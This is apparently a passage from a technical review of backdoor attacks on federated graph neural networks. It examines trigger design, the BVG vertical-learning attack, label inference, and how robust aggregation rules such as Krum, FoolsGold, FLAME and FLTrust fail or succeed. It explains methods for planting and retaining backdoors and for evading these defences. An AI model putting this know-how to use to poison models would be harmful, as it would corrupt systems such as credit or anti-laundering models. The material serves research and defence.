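Part of the difference comes from how much of the input the trigger makes up. A publication in Cora has about four neighbours before the cut and fewer afterwards. The averaging rule above also counts the publication itself, so a single trigger node attached to it supplies a sixth or more of the first-layer average. When the input is a whole graph, the readout combines the trigger with all the other nodes, and a three-node trigger is only a tenth of the nodes in an average NCI1 molecule.

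The default triggers for whole graphs were sometimes too small to be recognisable. An average AIDS molecule has 15.7 nodes, so the default trigger of 10% was only one or two nodes. Two nodes can form only a single edge, which every molecule already has. On DD and COLORS-3 the default was 30%, or about 85 and 18 nodes respectively. The very small size of some default triggers helps explain why larger ones worked better on whole graphs. For nodes, the success rate was often close to its maximum with three trigger nodes, so a larger trigger could improve it only slightly.

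The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Photo has an average of 34 neighbours per node, nearly nine times as many as Cora, so a trigger should be weaker there. It was weaker when Wan and colleagues divided the networks by community, with a success rate of 33% on Photo and 75% on Cora. But when they divided the networks randomly, it was stronger on Photo, with a success rate of 95% compared with 81% on Cora. The features of the trigger nodes, or how easily the model can tell the classes apart, may also play a part.

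The advantage of universal triggers on whole graphs is the least convincing result. In *Hide and Find*, GTA did far better than random triggers against whole graphs at a malicious share of 20%, the same share as one attacker among five. GTA has to train a generator, and the benchmark would produce the same ranking if that generator had trained poorly. A very small trigger would also leave the generator little to learn.

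### Success at honest clients

*Bkd-FedGNN* measures the attack success rate only on the malicious clients' data. For honest clients it reports a separate transferred attack success rate:

$$\text{transferred rate} = \frac{1}{K-M}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{honest}} \text{(success rate at client } i)$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $M$ the number of malicious ones. When all five clients are malicious there is nobody left to average over, and the rate is undefined.

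The formulas use each client's own parameters, which suggests that the researchers tested the clients' local models as well as the shared one. A malicious client's local model has just trained on triggered nodes, so a success rate above 90% there may mainly show that the client has learnt its own trigger. Testing local models would also explain why adding attackers sometimes lowered the rate. If a single attacker already succeeds nearly 100% of the time, more attackers can't improve the rate, and their independently planted triggers could interfere with one another.

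The transferred rate is the better guide to whether a launderer could use the backdoor at an honest bank. For GCN, the benchmark gives example rates of 24.5% for nodes and 61.9% for whole graphs, so the ranking reverses. However, most of the graph datasets have only two classes, while the node datasets have three to 15, so ordinary errors inflate the whole-graph rate more. Without the same measurement on an unattacked model, the two rates are not really comparable. According to the preprint, node backdoors spread to honest clients more readily with GCN than with GAT or GraphSAGE, while whole-graph backdoors spread less readily with GCN.

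Results from Wan and colleagues suggest that node backdoors do get into the shared model. They define attack success on the global model and report rates of 80% to 96% with random divisions of the network, although they too used the malicious clients' test nodes. The trigger still worked after averaging with the honest clients, which made up 70% of the total. If it works less well at an honest client, that client's own training may have weakened the backdoor, or its nodes may have different surroundings. Testing the global model on triggered nodes from both kinds of client, before any further training, would distinguish between these explanations.

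### Attacks designed for client subgraphs

Attacks that exploit the federated setting itself are still rare for node classification. The main example is FGLBA (Lu and colleagues, 2024), which fits a trigger to each node and coordinates the malicious clients. The 2025 version of *Bkd-FedGNN* still lists cooperation between attackers as an open problem, and Wan and colleagues and *FedLSG* both tested their defences on triggers from centralised training. Methods also don't simply carry over between node classification and graph classification. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) notes that existing attacks target either nodes or whole graphs, and proposes attacks that work across tasks as a direction for future research.

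Another approach leaves the network's structure unchanged. In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a node's own features as the trigger. They poison only nodes that already belong to the target class, so they don't need to change any labels. They developed the attack for centralised training, but federated versions of the idea now exist, and these need only one malicious client.

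Feature triggers suit a divided network because they don't depend on edges that may be lost when the network is split. In the example with accounts A to F, suppose the attacker changes A's own features and opens no new accounts. If A starts at 1 and every other account at 0, A's final state is 0.33 in the whole network and 0.42 when the payment to E is missing. In both cases, adding three accounts produced a lower value. Changing A's features would also be simpler for a launderer who can't open three more accounts at the same bank without attracting attention.

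## Can a participant that holds no labels plant a backdoor?

In experiments, a participant that holds no labels can plant a backdoor if it knows the true class of a few training nodes. An attack called BVG needed four such nodes and succeeded on more than 99% of triggered nodes in three citation networks. The attack may be harder to carry out in practice, because a real participant might not know what the classes are, and the party that holds the labels could look for signs of the attack that the experiments did not consider.

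### How the parties train one model

A participant may hold no labels in the vertical arrangement, where all parties have the same nodes but different features or edges for them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced BVG in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* and give the example of a credit model. A lender has transaction records and credit labels, a social network has data on who is connected to whom, and an online shop has data on what people buy.

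The parties first match their records so that each person is the same node for all of them. In every training step, the label holder picks a batch of nodes. Each party $k$ runs its own graph neural network, called the bottom model, on its own features and edges. It then sends the label holder an embedding $H_i^k$ for each node $i$. The label holder either concatenates a node's embeddings or averages them, as Arazzi, Krcek and colleagues (2023) describe in *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs*. It passes the result to a top model $g$, which predicts the class, and compares the predictions with the true labels $y_i$:

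$$L = \sum_i \ell\big(g(H_i^1, \dots, H_i^K),\, y_i\big)$$

The label holder updates the top model and returns to each party the gradient $\partial L / \partial H_i^k$, which shows how a change in that party's embedding would change the loss. The party uses the chain rule to update the parameters $\theta_k$ of its bottom model:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_i^k}\,\frac{\partial H_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}$$

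Nobody averages the parties' parameters, so honest parties do not dilute a malicious one in the usual way. If two parties each send 16 numbers per node and the label holder concatenates them, a malicious party controls half of the top model's input. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that all parties must also send embeddings whenever the trained model makes a prediction. The attacker can therefore insert the trigger on its own computer, without anyone opening accounts or making payments.

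### Why the attacker cannot relabel

The label holder computes the loss, so the other parties can send false embeddings but cannot change a label. Suppose the social network wants the model to approve bad borrowers. If it puts a trigger on random users, the lender still trains on their true labels, and the model learns that the trigger doesn't predict credit. The attacker has to put the trigger only on users who already have the target label, as in other clean-label attacks, but it doesn't know who they are.

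The participant can get some clues about labels from the returned gradients. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a class's score is $p - 1$ if the node belongs to that class and $p$ if it does not, where $p$ is the predicted probability. If $p$ is 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 or +0.6. The gradient passes through the top model before the attacker sees it, but it can still reveal the label. VILLAIN, an attack on vertical learning in general, starts from a known example and swaps embeddings between samples. According to *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the returned gradient is larger when the swapped embedding comes from a different class.

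### How BVG builds its trigger

BVG skips label inference and assumes that the attacker already knows a few training nodes of the target class, four by default. The attacker can't add a small subgraph as a trigger, because every party has the same list of nodes. Instead, it adds numbers to the features it holds. The trigger has one part for the node itself, one for its neighbours and one for their neighbours:

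$$a(G_i, \delta) = (x_i + \delta^0,\; X_{\text{1-hop}} + \delta^1,\; X_{\text{2-hop}} + \delta^2)$$

It stops at two steps because the bottom models have two layers.

In each training step, the attacker adds the current trigger to the four known nodes and sends the resulting embeddings. The label holder trains on them as usual. Since these nodes really do have the target label $y_t$, it unknowingly teaches the model to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker then uses the returned gradients to improve the trigger as well as its bottom model:

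$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the target label on the known nodes, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits the trigger's size to $\epsilon$. The same trigger works on any node, unlike the generated triggers that are tailored to each graph.

The appendix to a later preprint of the paper gives a step size of 0.2 and limits of 0.08 or 0.1. If the limit applies to each entry separately, every update moves every entry with a non-zero gradient to plus or minus the limit. The attacker then learns only the sign of each entry, and an entry can switch from one limit to the other in a single step.

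Changing the neighbours matters because message passing mixes their features with the node's own. In Cora, a node has about two neighbours in the attacker's half of the edges. If each of these has one further neighbour, and each layer averages a node with its neighbours, a trigger of strength 1 on the node alone has a strength of 0.33 in the node's final state. Adding the trigger to the two neighbours as well raises this to 0.78, and adding it to the further neighbours raises it to 1.

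The experiments show a similar pattern. On average, the attack succeeded 72% of the time when it changed only the node, 97% when it also changed the neighbours, and almost 100% when it used all three parts. The largest gain was for GAT on Cora_ml, where the success rate rose from 41% to 86% and then to 99.9%.

### Backdoor retention

Four nodes are a tiny part of the training data, and the model can forget the trigger from one epoch to the next. Zhao and colleagues saw the success rate of another attack on vertical learning fall from 100% to 0% within two epochs and return to 100% two epochs later. BVG is designed to prevent such swings by undoing updates that appear to weaken the backdoor, a step called backdoor retention.

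The attacker can't see the model's predictions during training, so it needs an indirect measure. It puts the trigger on ten random nodes, whose labels it need not know, and calculates the average cosine similarity of their embeddings $H_i$ in its own bottom model:

$$E = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i,j} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

The sum covers all 100 ordered pairs of the ten nodes, including each node paired with itself. If the trigger dominates, the embeddings should all point in nearly the same direction. From the sixth epoch on, the attacker keeps a new bottom model and trigger only if $E$ exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.9 to 0.985 depending on the model and dataset. Otherwise it restores the previous epoch's bottom model and trigger.

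A high $E$ does not prove the backdoor works, because the triggered nodes could all resemble one another and still be assigned to a class other than the attacker's target. But in the experiments, $E$ closely followed the success rate. Retention made the attack more stable, especially with GAT. It's less clear that retention improved the final results, because the first preprint, from October 2024, does not describe it but reports the same success rates for BVG, apart from rounding.

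### Results

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested BVG on Cora, PubMed and Cora_ml, a citation network with 2,810 nodes. They divided the features and edges equally between two parties, one of which held the labels. The bottom models were GCN, GAT and SGC, a simplified GCN. They ran each of the nine combinations of dataset and model five times.

They found no earlier backdoor attack designed for this setting, so they adapted six other methods. The table gives averages over the nine combinations, in percent, calculated from the published results. The figures without an attack come from the first preprint.

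| Attack | What the attacker does | Attack success rate | Range | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.5 | 4–8 | 73.7 |
| GF | Searches for adversarial changes using a copy of the top model | 31.5 | 16–51 | – |
| TECB | Learns a feature trigger, then poisons the top model | 45.7 | 12–90 | 57.0 |
| Feature replacement | Copies the features of a target-class node | 50.8 | 32–82 | 46.9 |
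| Edge trigger | Connects the node to the four known nodes | 61.1 | 45–83 | 66.0 |
| Fixed feature trigger | Adds a fixed pattern to the node's features | 86.9 | 66–99 | 70.1 |
| VILLAIN | Adds a fixed pattern to the embedding | 95.6 | 87–99 | 69.2 |
| BVG | Learns a trigger for the node and its neighbours | 99.8 | 99–100 | 70.7 |

BVG had the highest success rate in every combination, but VILLAIN, which does not use the graph, was only four points behind on average. That comparison used a VILLAIN trigger ten times as strong as its default. BVG's main advantage may be that it changes the embeddings much less.

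BVG reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 points compared with no attack, with an average drop of three points. This drop is modest, but it may not be negligible for a lender.

As with other learned triggers, some of BVG's success may come from adversarial changes that would also work on an honestly trained model. GF's low success rate doesn't rule this out, because GF searches differently. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* that one party's adversarial inputs can push the joint prediction towards a result that party wants.

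### Where the four labels come from

Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could obtain a few labels, for example by buying them. The attacker might also use an accomplice with a good credit record, if they knew that this person was in the training data. With only one known node, the attack had a success rate above 80% on Cora and good results on the other two datasets.

Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge unrealistic. The label holder has no obligation to explain the task, so the other parties may not know the number of classes, let alone which one to target. None of the nine attacks Zhao and colleagues reviewed would be feasible without such knowledge. They did not test BVG or any graph model, but their objection also applies to BVG. It is less convincing in the credit example, where the model's purpose would be hard to hide and "approve" is an obvious target.

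An attacker could also try to infer the labels. In BlindSage, a method by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker builds its own version of the top model and starts with a guess for every label. It calculates the gradients these guesses would produce, compares them with the gradients it received, and adjusts both the guesses and the model to reduce the difference. Even when the attacker didn't know the top model's architecture or the number of classes, BlindSage recovered 93% of the labels on Cora and 96% on PubMed with GCN. On the much larger Reddit network, it recovered only 28%.

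An attacker can use inferred labels to sort nodes into groups without knowing what each group means. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacker could plant a separate trigger for every group and find out after deployment what each one does. For example, a social network could try its triggers on a few users and see who gets a loan. But planting several backdoors at once is harder, and the triggers can interfere with one another. Errors in the inferred labels can also make the attack less effective. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests with another attack, lowering label quality by 20% cut the success rate by more than 25%.

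### How many parties take part

BVG's success rate fell only slightly when Yang, Chen and colleagues increased the number of parties from two to three and four. They argue that larger groups are unlikely, because dozens of companies with nearly the same customers would have to agree to cooperate. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) also describes two parties as more common in practice.

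The equal division of features is less realistic. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) examined real databases and found that parties hold very uneven shares of the features and that records often do not match exactly. An attacker with a tenth of the features would probably have much less influence than one with half, while an attacker with most of the useful data, such as a social network company, could have more.

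### Could the label holder notice?

Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how conspicuous the attack is by comparing each node's embedding with and without the trigger. The difference was much smaller for BVG than for VILLAIN, though slightly larger than for the other methods they compared. But the label holder receives only one version of each embedding, so it can only check whether that version looks unusual beside the embeddings of other nodes or is inconsistent with what the other parties send for the same node.

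Zhao and colleagues ran a test of the first kind on other attacks. When an attack worked well, a simple score separated poisoned embeddings from clean ones almost perfectly, even without labels. The same check might detect BVG, because retention favours triggers that make embeddings nearly identical. Four such nodes would be hard to find during training, but a few hundred loan applicants with almost the same embedding might stand out.

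The size of BVG's trigger is also uncertain. For PubMed, the appendix gives a limit of 0.08 in the text but 0.01 in a table. The same table lists the range of ordinary feature values as 0.0729, so at 0.08 the trigger would be larger than the features it is supposed to blend in with. The label holder never sees the features, so the trigger's size would matter only if it showed in the embeddings.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested four defences, each at five strengths. Adding noise to the returned gradients, or returning only the largest ones, had little effect. These two methods are meant to hide labels, and BVG already has the few it needs. BVG also uses only the signs of the gradients to update its trigger, which may make the updates less sensitive to such changes. Pruning suspicious neurons from the top model mainly reduced clean accuracy. Adding noise to the embeddings weakened the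 backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy.

The label holder can't use defences that delete suspicious edges, because it can't see the attacker's graph. Robust aggregation doesn't apply either, since the parties submit no model updates for a server to combine. If the label holder identifies the attacker, the remaining parties would usually have to train a new model to exclude it, because the top model needs every party's embeddings.

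## Do robust aggregation rules built for other data protect federated graph models?

Robust aggregation rules built for other data give federated graph models partial protection at best. In the broadest test on node classifiers, FLTrust and FLAME cut the average attack success rate from 87% to less than 50%, while the coordinate-wise median and FoolsGold barely changed it. On whole graphs, FLAME's results depend on the model and dataset. The results for Krum and Bulyan are hard to interpret because readers can't tell from the published score whether the backdoor works or the model has stopped working.

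### How the rules work

All of these rules operate on updates. A client's update is the difference between the parameters it returns and the global model it received.

With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter, so a few extreme values can't move the result far. This works if most clients are honest and their values lie close together.

Krum compares whole updates. Suppose $n$ clients take part and the server expects at most $f$ attackers. For each update $u_i$, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$:

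$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The server has to guess $f$, and the method's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$. According to *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), which presents another federated backdoor attack, the guarantees of this family of defences hold only when the number of malicious clients is bounded.

Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the selected values closest to their median. With 40 clients and four expected attackers, it selects 32 updates and averages 24 values per parameter. Its guarantee requires at least $4f+3$ clients, so with five clients it doesn't cover even one attacker.

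FoolsGold looks for clients that resemble each other too closely, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest clients have different data. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and measures how distinct the client is from its closest match:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

The server divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, computes $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, and clips the result to between 0 and 1 to get the client's weight. The complete rule also corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker, but this doesn't affect the examples below. The logarithm makes the weights change sharply, so a client that is 57% as distinct as the most distinct one gets a weight of 0.8, while a client below 38% gets a weight of 0.

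In *FLAME* (2021), the server clusters updates by direction and keeps the majority group, clips unusually long updates to shorten them, and adds random noise to weaken what remains of a backdoor. The method needs most clients to be honest, though *FLAME* presents it as free of strong assumptions about the attack or the clients' data.

FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset. In every round, the server trains on this data and compares each client's update with the server's own update. The client's weight is the cosine similarity between the two, or zero if that is negative. The server also rescales all client updates to the length of its own, so a client can't gain influence by sending a longer one.

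An invented example with five clients and two parameters shows how much the choice of aggregation rule matters. Krum is set to tolerate one attacker, and the server update that FLTrust uses as a reference points in the same direction as client B's update.

| Client | Update | Krum score | Highest similarity to another client | FoolsGold weight | FLTrust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.970 | 0 | 0.97 |
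| B | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.997 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.997 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | (4, 2) | 3 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Attacker | (1, 4) | 26 | 0.651 | 1 | 0.47 |

Krum selects B's update, (4, 1), which is also the coordinate-wise median. FLTrust reduces the attacker's share of the total weight from 20% to 11%. FoolsGold gives the attacker all the weight because the honest clients' updates are similar to one another and the attacker's is different from all of them.

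The outcome reverses if two attackers share a trigger and the honest clients differ. Suppose the attackers send (1, 4) and (1, 5), and three honest clients send (4, −2), (4, 1) and (3, 3). FoolsGold now gives both attackers a weight of zero. But if Krum is still configured for only one attacker, it selects (1, 4), because the attackers' updates are close together and the honest clients' updates are spread out.

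*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in federated image and text models, reports a similar result. When the attackers scaled up their updates and sent them all in a single round, the attack still succeeded on 76% of CIFAR-10 photographs under Krum. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, reduced the rate to below 1%.

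### Why attackers with different triggers may not look alike

FoolsGold depends on attackers sending similar updates. Xu and colleagues argue that this fails on graphs because attackers who use different subgraphs as triggers do not send similar updates. Wan and colleagues add that an attacker can put a trigger anywhere in a graph, which makes the updates even less alike.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose every update contains a part of length 3 that all clients share and a part of length 2 that comes from the client's own data. An attacker's update also has a part of length 2 that teaches the trigger. If the parts that differ are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, the cosine similarities are:

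| Pair of clients | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Two attackers with the same trigger | 13/17 = 0.76 |
| Two attackers with different triggers | 9/17 = 0.53 |

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. Attackers with the same trigger send more similar updates than two honest clients do, but attackers with different triggers send less similar ones. A distributed attack would therefore evade FoolsGold even if splitting the trigger did not strengthen the backdoor.

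Random graph triggers may not differ enough for this to happen. As explained earlier, small dense triggers can take only a few shapes, and a model trained on one often responds to another. Random placement and differences between the clients' ordinary graphs may matter more than the triggers' shapes.

FoolsGold also fails on images when all attackers use the same trigger. In *BackFed*, where a tenth of the clients were malicious, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 58% with plain averaging and 87% with FoolsGold. On a set of handwritten characters, it rose from 65% to 98%. One possible reason is that the server selected clients at random, so an attacker may often have been the only one in its round. The irregular structure of graphs can't explain these failures, because the data were images.

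### FoolsGold on whole graphs

Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold against their random triggers with five clients. One client was malicious in the centralised attack, and two were malicious in the distributed attack. On NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, both attacks were slightly more successful with FoolsGold than without it, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

On TRIANGLES, FoolsGold generally made the centralised attack much more successful. With GraphSAGE, the attack's success rate rose by about 20 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by more than 20. This happened because FoolsGold gave the lone attacker a weight of 1.00 and each of the four honest clients 0.00, as in the example above, so the global model was just the attacker's own model. If the training graphs were spread evenly across clients, that model was trained on about 7,200 graphs instead of 36,000, which could account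 for much of the lost accuracy.

In the distributed attack, FoolsGold gave both attackers a weight of 1.00 and the honest clients weights between 0.78 and 0.82. The attackers' share of the total weight rose from 40% to 45%, so the result was close to plain averaging. The success rate hardly changed with GraphSAGE.

These weights show that the two attackers were no more alike than the honest clients, but not that their different triggers were the reason. A direct test would compare how similar the attackers are when they share a trigger and when they don't.

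### The withdrawn claim about FLAME

The 2022 conference paper on these random triggers also reported that FLAME did not work against them. Xu and colleagues withdrew this claim in a revised version because they had implemented FLAME incorrectly, and they informed its developers.

The introduction to the 2024 journal version lists only two defences, FoolsGold and the robust learning rate (RLR), and the abstract says that neither of the two defences tested can eliminate the attacks without affecting the model's original task. But the article also includes new results for FLAME. With GCN and GAT, FLAME reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero on TRIANGLES but only by about 10 percentage points on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full. With GraphSAGE, the attack success rate rose on all three datasets and clean accuracy fell sharply.

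More noise generally reduced the attack's success rate on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, but it also reduced clean accuracy and made the results less stable. This trade-off may be particularly bad with five clients, because the noise is averaged over few honest updates.

RLR takes a vote on each parameter by adding up the signs of the clients' changes. If the total is too close to zero, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average. The idea is that attackers push some parameters in a direction that most clients don't support.

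On NCI1, RLR cut the centralised attack's success rate from about 100% to 20% with GCN but raised it with GAT and GraphSAGE. Both attacks became much less successful on PROTEINS_full and more successful on TRIANGLES. Clean accuracy fell to around 50% on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, which is no better than guessing. Always choosing the larger class would score 60% on PROTEINS_full.

Xu and colleagues suggest that RLR mistook honest updates for malicious ones and reversed them. This is plausible because there were so few clients. The signs of five clients' updates to a parameter can only add up to ±1, ±3 or ±5, so a threshold of four would require all five to agree. If the signs were random, the clients would agree on only one parameter in 16, and the server would reverse the updates to the other 94%. Real updates are not random, but the example shows how a rule could ruin a small federation's model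 even when every client is honest.

### Krum and Bulyan against newer attacks

*Hide and Find* tested FoolsGold, Krum and Bulyan against FedShift, the attack that keeps the original labels, and four others. Four of 40 clients were malicious, or two of 20 on DD. The paper reports a single score for each test, which combines the attack success rate $s$ with the clean accuracy $a$:

$$\text{score} = s \cdot a^{s}$$

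The score is close to $s$ when the attack rarely succeeds, whatever the accuracy, and equals $a$ when the attack always succeeds. It is meant to reward accuracy only if the attack works, since an accurate model that doesn't respond to the trigger is useless to the attacker.

FedShift scored highest or tied for highest with every defence and dataset. FoolsGold seems to have had little effect on FedShift, which averaged 0.68 against it and 0.71 in the earlier dilution test. That test had the same number of clients, no defence, and fewer altered graphs and features.

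The table below shows the scores under Krum and, to help interpret them, how the graphs divide between the two classes.

| Dataset | Class shares | Random triggers | GTA | Opt-GDBA | NI-GDBA | FedShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| NCI109 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
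| FRANKENSTEIN | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gossipcop | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

With Krum, the scores of all three attacks that relabel training graphs fell to zero on Gossipcop, but not on any other dataset. Random triggers scored higher with Krum than with FoolsGold on the other five datasets. On Eth-Phish&Hack, for example, they scored 0.04 with FoolsGold and 0.42 with Krum. Krum selects a single update, so it could have picked the attacker's, but it could also have produced a model that makes many mistakes.

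These cases can produce the same score. If a broken model assigns every graph to the target class, its attack success rate is 100% and its clean accuracy is the target class's share of the graphs, so its score equals that share. On NCI109 this would be 0.50, the same score that FedShift and NI-GDBA got. But a model with 62% clean accuracy and a 70% attack success rate would also score 0.50. On five of the six datasets, FedShift's score under Krum is within 0.05 of one of the class shares. Only its 0.78 on Eth-Phish&Hack is clearly too high for a model that gives every graph the same label.

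The zeros on Gossipcop are suspicious too. Without a defence, models on this dataset had a clean accuracy of about 83% at the same malicious share. A model that accurate would normally put at least a few graphs in the target class by mistake, with or without a trigger, so a rate of zero suggests that the defended model hardly ever chose the target class. If so, its clean accuracy would be about 50%, and an attack that searched the finished model and changed every answer would score 0.50, as NI-GDBA did.

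Krum makes such failures more likely because the server keeps only one client's update in each round. If the NCI109 training data were split evenly among 40 clients, each would have about 83 graphs. Bulyan averages many updates and should preserve more of the clients' work, yet its scores match Krum's to two decimal places in 27 of 30 cases. Perhaps both rules produced similarly poor models, or the two implementations were more alike than they should have been. Separate figures for accuracy and attack success would help to settle this.

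### Backdoor or broken model?

The missing figures matter for every test in which a rule damages the model. On a balanced two-class dataset, a model that guesses at random gives half of the triggered graphs the target label, and a model that gives every graph the same label has a success rate of either 100% or 0%. So when clean accuracy is around 50%, as with RLR on NCI1, the success rate is weak evidence about the backdoor, whether it is high or low.

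On TRIANGLES, FoolsGold gave all the weight to one client that had trained on the trigger, so the global model came entirely from that client. This makes a real backdoor more likely, but how much the trigger contributed to the success rate is still uncertain, because a less accurate model also makes more ordinary errors, and some of them will happen to be the target label.

The simplest check would be for the researchers to run the finished model on the same test graphs without the trigger and count how many it assigns to the target class. This needs no further training. If a model assigns 48% of unaltered graphs and 50% of triggered ones to that class, the trigger has almost no effect.

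To find out whether the rule or the attack damaged the model, they would also have to train under the same rule with only honest clients. In the first example above, if the attacker is removed, FoolsGold gives client A all the weight and ignores B, C and D. A federation like that would lose accuracy even without an attack, and if they tested it only with an attacker present, they could wrongly blame the attacker for the loss.

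*BackFed* includes such a baseline for images and text: the clean accuracy, under each defence, of a model trained from scratch without attackers. Attack success also needs a baseline, because one optimised trigger in the benchmark worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs before any client had poisoned its data. It later reached 100% under plain averaging, so poisoning accounts for only part of its success. Krum, the median and FoolsGold did not reduce that rate, although Krum had cut the rate for a fixed trigger from 58% to 5%. In tests of Opt-GDBA and FedShift against these rules, it is also unclear how much either attack depends on poisoning.

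### Which rules help node classifiers?

Wan and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They tested 14 conventional rules, not including Krum or Bulyan, as baselines for their own defence. The tests covered five networks, with four-node random triggers and a malicious share of 30%. They report how often the attack failed, which the table converts to a mean success rate, in percent, over the five networks.

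| Rule | Nodes divided at random | Nodes divided by community |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87 | 65 |
| Trimmed mean | 88 | 60 |
| Median | 86 | 57 |
| RLR | 87 | 66 |
| FoolsGold | 83 | 64 |
| FLAME | 47 | 36 |
| FLTrust | 45 | 40 |

FLAME and FLTrust clearly helped, and the other four rules did little. When the researchers divided the nodes at random, average clean accuracy under every rule in the table was within 1.5 points of that under plain averaging. The improvement therefore can't come from a large loss of clean accuracy, and RLR did not cause the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw with five clients.

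The success rates behind these averages varied widely by dataset. With FLTrust and a random division, the attack still succeeded on 69% of triggered nodes in PubMed but only 17% in Photo. The general pattern was the same for GTA's generated triggers, at least when the researchers divided the networks by community. FLAME cut the average success rate from 66% to 34% and FLTrust to 41%, while FoolsGold left it at 65%.

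Two other trigger types, Barabási–Albert and Watts–Strogatz, provide little evidence about any defence. They succeeded only about a quarter of the time under plain averaging, so a defence had few successful attacks to prevent.

Another rule, DnC, removes updates that are outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most. With networks divided by community, it reduced the average attack success rate to 34%, slightly better than FLAME. But clean accuracy averaged only 57%, compared with 81% under plain averaging, and was 41% on Cora. A model that misclassifies so many ordinary nodes can easily fail to give triggered nodes the target label too.

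These tests include no run without attackers, even for plain averaging. On Cora, divided by community, plain averaging had a clean accuracy of 62%, compared with 80% for FLTrust and 77% for FoolsGold. Without an attack-free run, we can't tell whether the attack damaged the averaged model or plain averaging worked badly with such different clients.

FLAME and FLTrust stopped helping when clients had very different proportions of each class. The average attack success rate was 52% with plain averaging, 53% with FLTrust and 51% with FLAME. An honest client that has hardly any examples of some classes may send an update that points well away from the majority's or the server's. Differences in node features were less of a problem, at least for FLAME, which reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 33%.

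FLAME and FLTrust both worked better against a larger number of attackers. With half of the clients malicious and a random division of the data, the attack's success rate was 86% under plain averaging, 52% with FLAME and 48% with FLTrust. FLAME's result is surprising because its clustering relies on an honest majority.

A success rate of 40% or 50% is still high, and attackers can benefit from any influence a rule leaves them. *FedLSG* argues that the poison that gets past a rule accumulates over the rounds because honest clients absorb it from the global model. In the simplified model used earlier, where honest training removes half of the backdoor in each round, cutting the attackers' combined weight from 30% to 15% lowers the backdoor's final strength from 0.46 to 0.26. If honest training removed nothing, the backdoor would still reach full strength after the cut, but more slowly.

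FLTrust also depends on clean data that the server may not have. Wan and colleagues note that such data is hard to collect in medicine and finance. A financial supervisor running the server might have confirmed laundering cases, but the data from those cases would have to resemble the banks' graphs. If the cases came mostly from large banks, FLTrust could give an honest small bank's updates less weight because its customers behave differently.

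## How do differences between clients' graphs affect a backdoor, and how long does it last?

In most tests on node classifiers, backdoors worked less well when the clients' data differed, though part of the drop may come from how researchers divide a network among clients. In one set of experiments, the average success rate fell from 87% to between 51% and 65%. Differences barely affected Opt-GDBA, the learned trigger for whole graphs. In a test on evenly divided graphs, its backdoor also survived 200 rounds of clean training almost intact, unless the trigger was large and 30% of clients were malicious.

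### How clients' data can differ

Many experiments shuffle one dataset and split it evenly among clients, so every client's data has a similar distribution. Real clients hold data with different distributions, usually called non-IID data. Labels differ if one bank has many confirmed launderers and another has almost none. Features differ if one bank's customers make large business payments and another's buy groceries. Structure differs if accounts have three payment partners on average at one bank and thirty at another. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data.

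Yang and colleagues simulated the most extreme label differences in one test of Opt-GDBA by giving each client graphs of a single class. In a milder version, one client might have 90% of its graphs in the first class, while another client might have 90% in the second. *Bkd-FedGNN* assigns each graph with label $i$ to client $i$ with probability $p$, so setting $p$ to 1 would also give each client only one label. The paper also tests clients with different numbers of graphs.

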